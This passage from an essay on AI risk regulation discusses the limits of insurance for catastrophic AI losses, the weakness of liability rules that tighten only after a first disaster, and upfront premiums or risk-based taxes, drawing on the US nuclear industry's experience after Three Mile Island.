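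Some losses would exceed any reserve or insurance policy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that larger ones, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure, are nearly uninsurable. Anthropic warns investors in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Trout finds that insurers price the dangers they have identified fairly well, even with little data, but have suffered ruinous losses from dangers they had not considered, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Payments after a disaster also mean little to managers who expect to have left by then, which Logue accepts is a serious weakness.

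The biggest drawback of any rule triggered by harm is the wait for the first catastrophe. If the chance of one is 1% a year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. Until one happens, an adaptive standard stays at its laxer level, and officials may relax it further as the danger comes to seem remote. The stricter standard applies only after the first catastrophe, so it can prevent only later ones. The threat of tightening may encourage some precaution before then, but only at companies that expect to still be in business under the new rules.

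A regulator therefore has to act before harm occurs, using evidence from tests, audits and near misses, and require whatever safety measures it can verify. It can also make developers pay in advance, through insurance premiums or a tax based on assessed risk. An upfront charge can reflect the risk of a disaster whose damages would exceed a company's assets, without itself exceeding them. However, it rewards hidden precaution only as far as the assessor can detect it.

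The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that paying in advance encourages precaution more than a distant threat of liability does. Since 1975, the law has required every operator to contribute when losses from an accident at any plant exceed the first layer of insurance. Trout observes that this shared liability did not lead operators to set up a mutual insurer or an effective body to police one another. They did both only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also began paying premiums upfront. That accident released little radiation, so the industry could learn from it without great harm, but the first AI catastrophe may not be as mild.
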